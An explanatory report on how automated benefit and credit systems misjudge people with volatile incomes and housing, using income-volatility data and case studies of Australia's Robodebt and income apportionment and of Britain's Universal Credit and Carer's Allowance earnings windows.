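# How AI and automated systems fail people with irregular incomes, housing and work schedules

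## What makes a life irregular, and how automated systems represent time

Automated decision systems are computer programs that governments, lenders, hospitals and employers use to judge people's circumstances, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how likely a borrower is to repay, or which patient needs a follow-up call. Some apply rules that officials wrote, and others use statistical models that developers fitted to past cases. Nearly all of them need facts tied to a date or period. Income is recorded per week, month or year, and an address is where someone lived on the day they submitted the form.

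An assessment window is the period over which a system adds up or averages facts about a person. The choice of window matters little for someone with a salary and a long lease, whose months are much alike, but a great deal for someone with an irregular life. Irregular here means that income, housing or working hours change often and without a steady pattern, not that such lives are rare.

### Irregular is different from rare

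Developers of statistical models already worry about rare cases, the types of people or events with few examples in the data. A model fitted to eleven patients with an uncommon disease will probably do badly on the twelfth, and developers usually address this by collecting data on more patients.

A system trained on millions of examples can still fail people with irregular lives. Suppose a lender fits a model to ten million pay records, half of them from people whose pay varies widely. If each record shows only last month's pay, the model has a misleading income figure for five million people. Adding ten million more records of the same kind won't fix this, because the problem lies in each person's own history or in the period of it that the system uses.

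A life can be irregular without being rare. No two freelancers have the same twelve monthly figures, but a model given all twelve can learn what tends to follow a wide spread or a long decline, and many people share those features. Some people's lives are both rare and irregular, but a practical way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what would fix the error. The problem is rarity if the model needs data from more people like this one, and irregularity if it needs more months of this person's record or a different time window.

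### Two workers on 24,000 a year

Suppose a clerk and a stagehand each earn 24,000 a year. The clerk gets 2,000 every month, while the stagehand gets 3,200 in each of six busy months and 800 in each of six slack ones.

| | Clerk | Stagehand |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Mean per month | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1,200 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.60 |
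| Months above 2,200 | 0 | 6 |

The standard deviation measures how far the monthly figures typically lie from their mean. Every one of the stagehand's months is exactly 1,200 away from the mean of 2,000, so the standard deviation is 1,200. Dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 0.60. (Statisticians who treat the twelve months as a sample divide the sum of squared deviations by eleven instead of twelve, and get a coefficient of 0.63.) The coefficient is a common measure of income volatility, or how much a person's income varies from one period to the next.

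Suppose an agency pays 300 a month to anyone who earned no more than 2,200 that month. This limit is a cliff edge, meaning that a small change in income or hours removes a whole payment. A worker whose monthly earnings rise from 2,200 to 2,201 gains 1 and loses 300. Over the year, the clerk collects 3,600 and the stagehand 1,800, although they earn the same amount. If the agency used a yearly window, both would average 2,000 a month and collect 3,600.

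The arithmetic leaves out the delay in restarting benefits after a job ends. Hamilton, deCamara and Roll (2026) interviewed four low-wage US workers for *Navigating Precarity*, and several described losing food assistance when they worked full time. When a job ended, agencies wanted formal verification before they restarted benefits, which left gaps with neither wages nor help. Four interviews can't show how common this is, but a stagehand who alternates good and bad months could face that delay several times a year.

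Hannagan and Morduch (2015) point out in *Income Gains and Month-to-Month Income Volatility* that steady weekly pay looks uneven when it is added up by calendar month, because some months have five paydays. Even a clerk who receives the same 24,000 in 52 weekly payments gets about 1,846 in eight months and about 2,308 in the other four, so she goes over the limit of 2,200 four times a year without any change in her pay.

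The order of the months also doesn't affect the coefficient of variation. The stagehand's is 0.60 whether the good and bad months alternate or the six good months come in a block. If they alternate, the average over any two-month window is exactly 2,000, the same as the clerk's, but if the good months come in a block, most two-month averages are either 3,200 or 800.

A new hairdresser's monthly income climbs by 200 at a time, from 900 in January to 3,100 in December. She too earns 24,000 over the year. Her coefficient of variation is about 0.35 and she spends five months above 2,200, yet her income never falls. Hannagan and Morduch also warn that a steady trend can be mistaken for ups and downs. Her history is a non-stationary trajectory, one whose average level, spread or pattern changes over time, so the past is a weaker guide to the future. In December, she earns 1,100 more than her monthly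 average for the year.

For this reason, a single volatility figure can group together people in quite different situations. *Policymakers Must Address Earnings Instability*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPR, sorts workers over a four-month period by whether their monthly hours rose by at least 20 percent, fell by at least 20 percent, did both, or did neither. Workers with only large increases may be doing well, while those with repeated large drops probably aren't.

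Five design choices build a regular life into a system, whether or not anybody meant them to:

- With a snapshot taken as permanent, the system treats one month as the person's lasting condition, so the stagehand appears to earn 38,400 a year or 9,600 depending on the date of the form.
- With an average over a long window, the system divides a year's total by twelve and wipes out the six months of 800.
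- With a hard limit in a short window, the system tests each month separately and cuts off the stagehand in half of them.
- With change counted as a warning sign, the system treats a new job, address or income as grounds for suspicion, whatever the reason for it.
- With a record assumed complete, the system reads a month without an entry as a month in which nothing happened, when the person may have been between addresses or earning cash.

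### How many people live this way

In 2025, 30 percent of US adults had income that varied at least occasionally from month to month, according to *Income and Expenses*, a chapter on the Federal Reserve's yearly household survey. Eleven percent of adults had struggled to pay bills because of this variation. Income varied for 58 percent of self-employed people, 28 percent of employees and 17 percent of retirees. Hannagan and Morduch report a similar pattern in the 2013 survey, in which 21 percent of respondents had some unusually high or low months and another 10 percent said their income often varied quite a bit.

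Those are people's own impressions, and someone whose pay varies by 5 percent may well call it steady. Payroll records show far more movement. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) used a US payroll company's records from 2010 to 2023 to track monthly pay within continuing jobs. Pay differed from the previous month's in 70 percent of months. For hourly workers, who make up about 60 percent of the US workforce, it differed in 92 percent of months. Their median change was 9 percent, and in a quarter of months the change was at least 21 percent. For salaried workers, the median change was zero. Hourly pay changed mainly because hours changed, since the wage itself rarely did. Roughly half of a typical worker's volatility came from swings in the total hours the employer needed, and scheduling practices added more.

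These figures leave out some of the biggest swings because the researchers dropped months without pay and the first and last month of every job. They also corrected for months with five paydays, so those extra paydays don't explain the result. The pattern isn't limited to the United States. In *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling*, Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues found that in Norway, earnings within a job change by at least 23 percent in a quarter of months.

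Yearly data hide nearly all of this. Ganong and colleagues estimate that a little over half of any deviation in an hourly worker's pay carries over to the next month (a coefficient of 0.57), so about a thousandth of it remains after twelve months. Seasonal patterns, measured by the worker's own pay change in the same month a year earlier or by the employer's usual pattern for that month, explain only 3 to 13 percent of the variation in hourly workers' pay changes. Past pay is therefore a poor guide to an hourly worker's future pay, which fits the definition of an irregular life, and there are tens of millions of such workers. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Earnings instability* (2025) notes that two workers with the same annual income can face very different financial risks as a result.

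An earlier study, the JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Weathering Volatility 2.0* (2019), looked at whole family incomes instead of single jobs. It used the checking accounts of six million families from 2013 to 2018 to compute each family's coefficient of variation over rolling twelve-month windows. The median was 0.38, slightly higher than for a family whose income is average for six months, 50 percent above average for three and 50 percent below for three. The typical family's income was more than 25 percent away from its own median in almost five months of the year.

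Families' income volatility also changed from year to year. When the researchers sorted families into fifths by volatility, only 29 percent of those in the middle fifth were still there a year later, and only about half of those in the steadiest and the most volatile fifths. Income level was much more stable, with 72 percent of families staying in the same income fifth from 2013 to 2014. So when a system labels someone "stable" based on last year's data, that label goes out of date quickly.

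The study included only accounts with at least five transactions in each of 75 consecutive months and an average monthly income of at least $400. This excluded families that lost their account for a winter, even though the study was about instability. The researchers acknowledge that the poorest families are underrepresented.

The US Financial Diaries, a project from 2012 and 2013, collected more detail from fewer households. Fieldworkers met low- and moderate-income households every two to four weeks and tried to log every dollar. After excluding tax refunds and the most volatile 5 percent of households, Hannagan and Morduch found an average coefficient of variation of 0.39 among the 244 households with enough data. On average, a household's income was more than 25 percent below its mean in 2.5 months of the year and more than 25 percent above it in 2.6 months. The sample doesn't represent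 the country, but the diaries showed early on that monthly swings of this size were real and not just the result of faulty memory.

The sources seem to disagree about whether volatility is concentrated among low earners. In the diaries, the coefficient was 0.55 for households below the poverty line and 0.34 for those between the line and three times the line. The Federal Reserve's full survey report (2026) shows the same pattern. Income varied for 46 percent of adults with family income under $25,000 and 21 percent of those at $100,000 or more, and this variation caused trouble with bills for 23 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. But in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's bank data, the highest-income fifth had the most volatile incomes.

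Most of the conflict comes from bonuses. Ganong and colleagues describe a salaried worker who gets one extra month's pay once a year. Her standard deviation is 29 percent, the same as that of a worker whose hours vary at random all year. In their payroll data, the median monthly change falls from 11 percent in the lowest pay quarter to zero in the highest, while the standard deviation is largest at the top. They have a good argument for preferring the median, since salaried workers' spending barely responds to their income swings, whereas hourly workers' spending does. The bank data fit this reading, since high-income families had more upward spikes and low-income families had larger dips. So frequent, unpredictable and downward changes are concentrated among low earners, though far from confined to them. Even in the best-paid quarter of hourly workers, the median monthly change was 7 percent.

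There is less evidence on housing. In 2024, 11.2 percent of US households moved, a record low for a survey that has run for nearly 20 years, according to Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026). Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) gives a similar figure for individuals, about one in nine, down from 20 percent in the 1960s. The rate was 21.7 percent for renters and 5.5 percent for owners in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017).

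A one-year rate can't distinguish someone who moved once to a bigger home from someone staying on their fourth sofa in a few months. Researchers who study repeated moves use longer windows. *Residential Mobility, Housing Instability, Adverse Childhood Experiences* counts a US child as a frequent mover after four or more moves since birth. In its sample, 12.2 percent of children met that threshold and 39 percent had never moved. *The impact of health shocks on housing instability* instead counts address changes over four years in the records of New York's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The British review *Exploring the impact of housing insecurity on the health and wellbeing* notes that there is no standard definition and adopts one from the Children's Society, a charity. That definition covers people who face or risk multiple moves that they did not choose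 and that relate to poverty. Whether a move was chosen matters because an address field records an eviction the same way as a move to a better job. None of these figures gives the share of adults who move repeatedly.

### Fixed rules, learned models and two kinds of error

A fixed rule run by computer applies a formula that people wrote down, such as "if this month's income exceeds 2,200, pay nothing". Anyone with the rulebook can work out the answer by hand and trace a bad result to a particular line. A learned model gets its formula from data. Developers choose an outcome, such as missed loan payments, and an algorithm adjusts numerical weights until the formula predicts past borrowers' outcomes as closely as possible from facts about them. The result is often a risk score, which ranks people by the estimated chance of the outcome. Language models are also learned models, trained on huge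 amounts of text to answer in words. To fix a problem, an agency can amend a rule, but a model may need new inputs or retraining. With either kind of system, someone must first decide what "income" means and over what period to measure it, and the stagehand can lose out through that decision.

A model's predictions can be wrong for two reasons. Irreducible error is error that no model could remove with the facts available. For example, if a manager has not yet drawn up next month's rota, no model can work out a stagehand's hours from past pay. Learning error is error that more data or a better model could remove, as when a crude model misses a clear pattern in twelve months of payslips. The only way to find out how much of each there is is to measure it.

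Neither term fits a fixed rule that gets last March wrong. A payslip records what the stagehand earned that month. A system that enters 2,000 for March because the year's pay averaged 2,000 a month is replacing a known figure with a false one, not making a prediction.

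## Australia's Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly over fortnights

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used yearly tax records to look for welfare overpayments and reclaim money from recipients. It ran from 2015 to November 2019. The calculation used a fixed rule, not a learned model. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a total evenly over shorter periods as if the person had earned the same amount in each.

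The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, and that their payment for that fortnight falls once their income passes a threshold. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is therefore due the full payment for it, however much they earned earlier in the year.

### From tax record to debt

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reconstructed what the Department of Human Services did. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reprinted the overview of the inquiry's report, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes much the same steps:

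1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for a person over a financial year.
2. A program compared this total with what the person had declared while on benefit, and picked out the people whose figures differed.
3. The department wrote to those people and told them to go online and explain the difference.
4. If a person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
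5. Where the averaged income for a fortnight was higher than the reported income, and high enough to reduce the benefit, the program treated the difference in benefit as a debt. The department could add a 10 percent penalty.
6. The department recovered the money from current benefits, repayment plans or tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who didn't respond.

Step 4 caught honest people who did as the letter asked. They could confirm a correct yearly total from their employer with no warning that the program would then spread it over months when they weren't working.

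Here is a simplified example with invented benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, when she has no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
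| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt per fortnight | None | A$450 |

Her yearly income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. That is A$900 over the threshold, so the rule cuts her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. The false debt is A$450 × 13 = A$5,850. The 10 percent penalty raises it to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 she received and was entitled to.

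Averaging can also be harmless, even when pay is uneven. Suppose someone under the same invented rules is on benefit all year and earns A$300 and A$900 in alternate fortnights. Her correct payments are A$400 and A$100. On an average income of A$600, she would get A$250 each fortnight. Both methods pay A$500 over two fortnights, so an agency that offsets the underpayments against the overpayments finds no debt. The totals match because each extra dollar she earns between A$100 and A$1,100 in any fortnight reduces her payment by 50 cents. They stop matching if her income leaves that range, or if the average includes pay from a time when she wasn't claiming.

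### How often averaging could have been right

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, examined this question for the Royal Commission and summarised his findings on the blog Austaxpolicy. He used government data on people who received any of five payments between 2010-11 and 2018-19. Recipients of those payments made up about 91 percent of the people whose records the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

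Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. The share was under 3 percent for youth payments, around 5 percent for Austudy (a student payment) and Newstart (then the main unemployment payment), and 5 to 10 percent for parenting payments. Among people with variable income, more than 90 percent had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by more than A$100, and more than 80 percent had periods when it differed by more than A$200.

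For at least nine in ten recipients with earnings, a yearly average gave the wrong income for some fortnights. This doesn't mean that nine in ten debts were false, because errors can cancel out and some people had under-reported. Whiteford's figures also describe recipients in general, while the program selected people with a mismatch. Averaging was probably even less accurate for that group, since anyone who worked for half the year and claimed for the other half would show a mismatch even if they had reported their income correctly.

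Many people received benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015-16, about 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Students were especially likely to be affected by averaging because the Australian tax year starts in July and courses usually start around the new year. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, worked full time for the first six months of a tax year and then claimed Austudy while she studied. The department averaged her pay over all twelve months.

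Whiteford also points out that governments had changed social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The people with the most uneven earnings were often doing what these changes were meant to encourage.

### Why legal advice and tribunal rulings didn't stop it

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, according to the Royal Commission's overview, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system. News reports that summer described debts that were demonstrably wrong, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and a young man's suicide.

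The government had known about the legal problem for two years by then. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March did not mention averaging, and its drafters falsely wrote that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers during the drafting.

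In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, looked into the scheme. Social Services obtained new in-house legal advice that the government could average income "as a last resort" if a person gave no information, but the lawyer cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address it. The anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and referred no one to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal charge. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited that report whenever critics questioned the scheme's legality.

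Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal correctly set aside a number of debts because an average alone couldn't show what someone had earned in a fortnight. Human Services corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question, but it risked losing. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department didn't have it finalised or act on it.

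Two Federal Court cases finally forced the government to change the scheme. In the first, Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over matching dates. The government then settled the second case, Amato's, and accepted a court declaration against itself. On 19 November 2019, it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone.

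### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, including those of people who did owe something, so these figures don't measure how much of the debt was false. It also settled a class action in November 2020. The Royal Commission's 2023 report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

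A second settlement followed an appeal from the first. In September 2025, Attorney-General Rowland announced A$475 million in compensation in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the full settlement at A$548.5 million. The court approved it in June 2026, bringing the scheme's cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, an average of roughly A$3,800 each.

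Most of that money was still unpaid in late 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027, with individually assessed claims taking longer. A lump sum could have counted as income and cut someone's benefit, so Parliament passed a bill in September to exempt the payments, as recorded in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government also planned an income tax exemption, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. One dispute remained in August, when the company that funded the class action appealed over its own share, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

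### Income apportionment: the same idea over two fortnights

For about 30 years, Australia's benefit agency also used a less drastic method called income apportionment, which divided the earnings on a payslip evenly across two or more benefit fortnights. According to Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment*, the agency did this when an employer's pay period didn't line up with the benefit fortnight, the payslip didn't show which days the person had worked, and staff had no other information.

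Matthew Chaplin's case shows how easily this happened. He was a casual grocery worker on youth allowance in 2014 and 2015. According to the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), his benefit fortnights ran from Thursday to Wednesday, his working weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, and his payslips gave only the week's total hours. Every second payslip therefore covered three days in one fortnight and four in the next, and nobody could tell which of those days he had worked.

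Apportionment errors were usually much smaller than Robodebt's. In *Miscalculation*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, Klapdor describes a hypothetical recipient whose correct benefit over two fortnights is A$526.50. Apportionment gives A$463.80, a false overpayment of A$62.70. The agency was spreading actual payslip amounts over neighbouring fortnights, and people were often on benefit in both, so many of the errors cancelled out. The median affected debt was A$330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

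Small errors still added up. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report, found apportionment unlawful from around 2003 until the law changed in December 2020. In a second report in December 2023, the Ombudsman noted that the agency had initially identified about 100,000 potentially affected cases. The official estimate later rose to 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion, with the practice going back to at least 1991. Klapdor reports that when officials recalculated a sample, most of the debts went down. The minister, Katy Gallagher, emphasised that apportionment had lowered the debts of up to a third of those affected. These claims can both be true, but a person can't tell from them whether their own debt was too high.

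The government chose to make the old calculations lawful after the fact, and in December 2025 Parliament validated apportionment for income earned between July 1991 and 6 December 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The government argued that people had fully repaid 97 percent of the debts, that the average debt was 19 years old, and that manual recalculation would occupy thousands of officials for years (Office of Impact Analysis, 2025). This practical argument is strong where the payslips no longer exist, but weaker for people who still owe money, whose paused repayments Services Australia began restarting in June 2026.

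In return, people can apply for a payment on each affected debt. TasCOSS's *Australian Government* lists payments of A$200 for debts from A$200 to A$1,999, A$400 for debts up to A$4,999, and A$600 for larger debts. For debts under A$200, the payment equals the debt. Anyone who accepts gives up legal action over the debt. Applications close on 29 January 2027, with a possible extension to January 2028 in special circumstances, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*.

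Chaplin lost his own case in June 2026. He argued that the agency couldn't count income at all if it didn't know when he had earned it, but the High Court held that such income counts in the fortnight he received it. Legal Aid NSW welcomed the clarity in its *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), but noted that apportionment had produced a large number of unlawful debts. Since December 2020, all employment income has counted when the employer pays it. Paydays are recorded, so the agency no longer has to guess, but a late payment can still put income in a fortnight when the person did no work.

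### Could averaging work as a first screen?

The department's main defence was that averaging was only a fallback, since anyone could correct the figure by sending in payslips. This defence has some merit, because employers' yearly totals are useful evidence and can reveal income that a person never declared. Averaging isn't always unfair, either. British officials have left some claimants worse off by refusing to average their income when the law allowed it.

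But a yearly income total can't show on its own whether someone owes a debt, or how much. The A$26,000 earned by the woman in the simplified example created no debt, because she earned it all before she claimed. Suppose another person is on benefit for all 26 fortnights and declares A$10,000, while her employer reports A$13,000. If both figures are gross pay for the same work, she has failed to declare A$3,000, whatever the timing. Her debt could still be anything from nothing to A$1,500, depending on which fortnights the missing income belongs to. The discrepancy is a good reason to check her payslips, but it isn't enough to work out what to bill her.

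Averaging gives a sound final figure when pay is steady and the employer's dates match the benefit dates, which is close to the Solicitor-General's test. More error is acceptable when averaging is only used to select cases for review, provided that someone then finds out the real fortnightly figures and doesn't treat silence as proof. Robodebt's main failure was treating silence as proof. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department was writing to old addresses about work from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. People who had often changed jobs and homes were the most likely to miss the letter and the least able to answer it, and averaging also distorted their incomes the most.

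Before Robodebt, the department used the same tax data to select about 20,000 files a year for compliance officers to review, choosing those with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. Officers checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get pay details from the employer. Robodebt handed this work to recipients, who had no such powers, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Because an officer's time costs money, the department had previously concentrated on the strongest cases, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. Automation made it cheap to pursue the weaker cases that remained, where a discrepancy was less likely to mean a debt.

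Human review alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agency apportioned income unlawfully for decades even when it had people's payslips. Outsiders also need to be able to see and challenge the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. In September 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government had still not committed to such safeguards, and the independent MP Kate Chaney had introduced a bill to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review.

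## Britain: monthly pay windows and a weekly earnings limit

Robodebt went wrong by spreading a year's pay over fortnights. Two British benefits use much shorter windows, but people have still lost money because of when their wages arrived. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, adds up earnings by the month. Carer's Allowance, a flat payment for people who look after a disabled person, has a weekly earnings limit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs both, and both calculations follow fixed rules.

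### How payroll reports become a monthly award

British employers send a report to the tax authority, HMRC, every time they pay an employee, and HMRC passes the figures to DWP. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, notes that the feed began in 2012 and leaves out self-employed people and some small employers. For most employees on Universal Credit, a program then does the following:

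1. It adds up the take-home pay that employers reported during the claimant's assessment period, a window of one calendar month. The start date depends on when the claim began.
2. It subtracts a work allowance, which is an amount that parents and people with limited ability to work can earn before their benefit falls.
3. It takes 55 pence off the benefit for each remaining pound.
4. It issues the payment about a week after the window closes.

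The window's dates are fixed, but paydays can move. Suppose a mother's window runs from the 28th of one month to the 27th of the next, and her employer normally pays her on the 28th. 28 June 2026 was a Sunday, so her employer would have paid her on Friday the 26th. The window from 28 May to 27 June would then include two paydays, and the next window would include none.

In an example with invented amounts, she takes home £1,000 a month, has a work allowance of £400 and would get £1,200 in benefit if she earned nothing.

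| | Two ordinary months | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Wages counted | £1,000 and £1,000 | £2,000 and £0 |
| Deduction | £330 and £330 | £880 and £0 |
| Benefit | £870 and £870 | £320 and £1,200 |
| Total benefit | £1,740 | £1,520 |

She loses £220, 55 percent of the £400 allowance she couldn't use in the month without a wage. The rest of the difference evens out over the two months, but she still has to get through July on a benefit payment of £320. Her pay is steady, and a colleague with the same job and payday who happened to claim on the 10th of a month would have one wage in every window and lose nothing.

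### Johnson and Pantellerisco

Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers with monthly wages took DWP to the High Court over this and won in January 2019. The judges read the regulations as letting DWP adjust the figures when the wages received in a window clearly didn't reflect the pay for that window.

In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that reading but still ruled for the mothers. It held that wages count in the window in which the claimant receives them, as DWP had argued. But Lady Justice Rose found that the government had acted irrationally by making no exception for people in the mothers' position. This test is very hard to meet, because a court has to conclude that no reasonable minister would have made the same choice. She reasoned that the problem was narrow and predictable, and that whether it affected someone depended on how dates happened to fall. It also worked against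 Universal Credit's aim of encouraging work, since a claimant might sensibly turn down a job because of its payday. DWP argued that an automated system needs clear rules, but the judge didn't accept that an exception for this group would cause serious disruption.

Sharon Pantellerisco's case was about four-weekly pay and the benefit cap, which limits the total benefits a household can receive. The cap doesn't apply in a month when the claimant earns at least a set amount, which the government based on 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week, but her employer paid her every four weeks.

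At an illustrative wage of £10 an hour, someone who works exactly the required 16 hours a week earns £640 every four weeks. The monthly threshold is 16 × £10 × 52 ÷ 12, or about £693. There are 13 four-weekly paydays in a year, so 11 of the 12 monthly windows usually contain one payday and the other contains two. She therefore falls about £53 short in 11 months, although her annual pay of £8,320 equals the threshold for the year.

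The High Court found this irrational in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in October 2021. It held that ministers could reasonably keep a rule that compares the pay received each month with a single figure. It considered the problem in *Johnson* narrower and easier to fix, whereas providing for four-weekly pay raised broader choices about the design of an automated benefit, which courts generally leave to ministers. That is a defensible view of the role of judges, but the ruling left the calculation unchanged.

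The government changed the regulations in November 2020 in response to *Johnson*. UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026) records a minister's October 2026 answer describing the current guidance. If an employee paid each calendar month receives more than one payment from the same employer in a window, DWP may count one of them in a different window to keep a regular pattern. The guidance also covers earnings that an employer reported late or in the wrong window.

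The wording helps people with a regular monthly wage that looked irregular only because of the calendar. It doesn't cover people on weekly, fortnightly or four-weekly pay, or someone who changes jobs and gets a last wage from one employer and a first wage from another in the same month. It also does little for people whose monthly wage really does go up and down, because there is no regular pattern to restore.

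### A carer £6 under the limit

Carer's Allowance dates from 1976 and involves far more clerical work. To qualify, a person must spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone on a disability benefit. In 2025/26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny over this limit in a week loses the whole £83.30.

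Suppose a shop worker who looks after her father earns £150 and £230 in alternate weeks. Her average is £190, which is £6 under the limit. If DWP tests each week on its own, she is over the limit in 26 weeks of the year and owes 26 × £83.30 = £2,165.80, although she earned only £884 above the limit across those weeks. A colleague who earns £190 every week owes nothing on the same annual earnings of £9,880.

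Regulations from 1996 let DWP's decision makers use average weekly earnings when a carer's pay fluctuates and has changed more than once. If the work follows a recognisable cycle, they can average over one full cycle. Otherwise they can average over five weeks, or over another period if that gives a more accurate figure. The shop worker's cycle lasts two weeks, so her average is £190 a week and she keeps every payment.

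But the regulations only say that decision makers "may" do this. They don't explain how to recognise a cycle or whether staff can look back at past weeks, and Sayce describes how tribunals gave different answers:

- In 2003 a Social Security Commissioner called averaging a matter of judgement with perhaps no right answer, and thought it proper to wait five weeks or more to see whether a change was a blip.
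- In 2012 the Upper Tribunal held that a later recalculation should use only what a decision maker could have known at the time. DWP took this to mean that it could average future earnings but not past ones.
- In 2023 the Upper Tribunal decided that looking back was no obvious bar to averaging.
- In a case that the press reported in February 2025, a lower tribunal averaged a carer's income over a whole year, and her debt disappeared.

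By then DWP had nearly stopped averaging. In 2020 it issued internal guidance with such tight conditions that several staff told Sayce they had never had a case that qualified, or had one "once in a blue moon". Sayce found that the guidance conflicted with the regulations, and that DWP had apparently issued it without testing it or consulting its own policy or legal teams. DWP didn't publish the guidance. On its website, the government kept telling carers that DWP might average their earnings but didn't give a period, and many carers assumed the period was the tax year.

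DWP had a category for "irregular earners", whose pay often moved above and below the limit without a pattern that staff could identify. These carers posted in batches of payslips, and staff assessed each week separately and paid the allowance in arrears. This prevented debts, but the carers with the least regular pay could not have their earnings averaged and sometimes waited a long time for their money.

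Even carers who understood the weekly test could fail it because of when their employer paid them. One NHS worker received a one-off £200 bonus during the pandemic and had to repay about £300 of Carer's Allowance for that month. Others went over the limit when a pay rise arrived late, with several months' arrears in one payslip. Some employers run payroll in blocks of four, four and five weeks, and carers told Sayce that DWP had sometimes treated the five-week payment as a breach of the limit.

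### How many carers had debts

In December 2024, DWP asked Liz Sayce, a disability policy expert, to investigate. She found that between 2019 and 2024, DWP had detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who combined caring with paid work. DWP had never worked out this figure before she asked for it. It had compared the number of overpayments with the number of all claimants, most of whom have no job and so can't breach an earnings limit. In February 2025, 86,900 people in England and Wales had an outstanding debt from earnings-related overpayments.

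Neither number measures the harm from the lack of averaging. Both include carers who took a job and didn't tell DWP, and the 86,900 includes some people who made fraudulent claims. Sayce tried to separate the causes but couldn't, because DWP didn't hold the data. The true share of working carers with an overpayment could be well above one in five, though, because DWP had looked at only about half of the warnings it received. Fluctuating pay is common in this group. According to DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, 17 percent of recipients have earnings, and research that DWP published in 2024 found that two in five of those had hours that changed from week to week.

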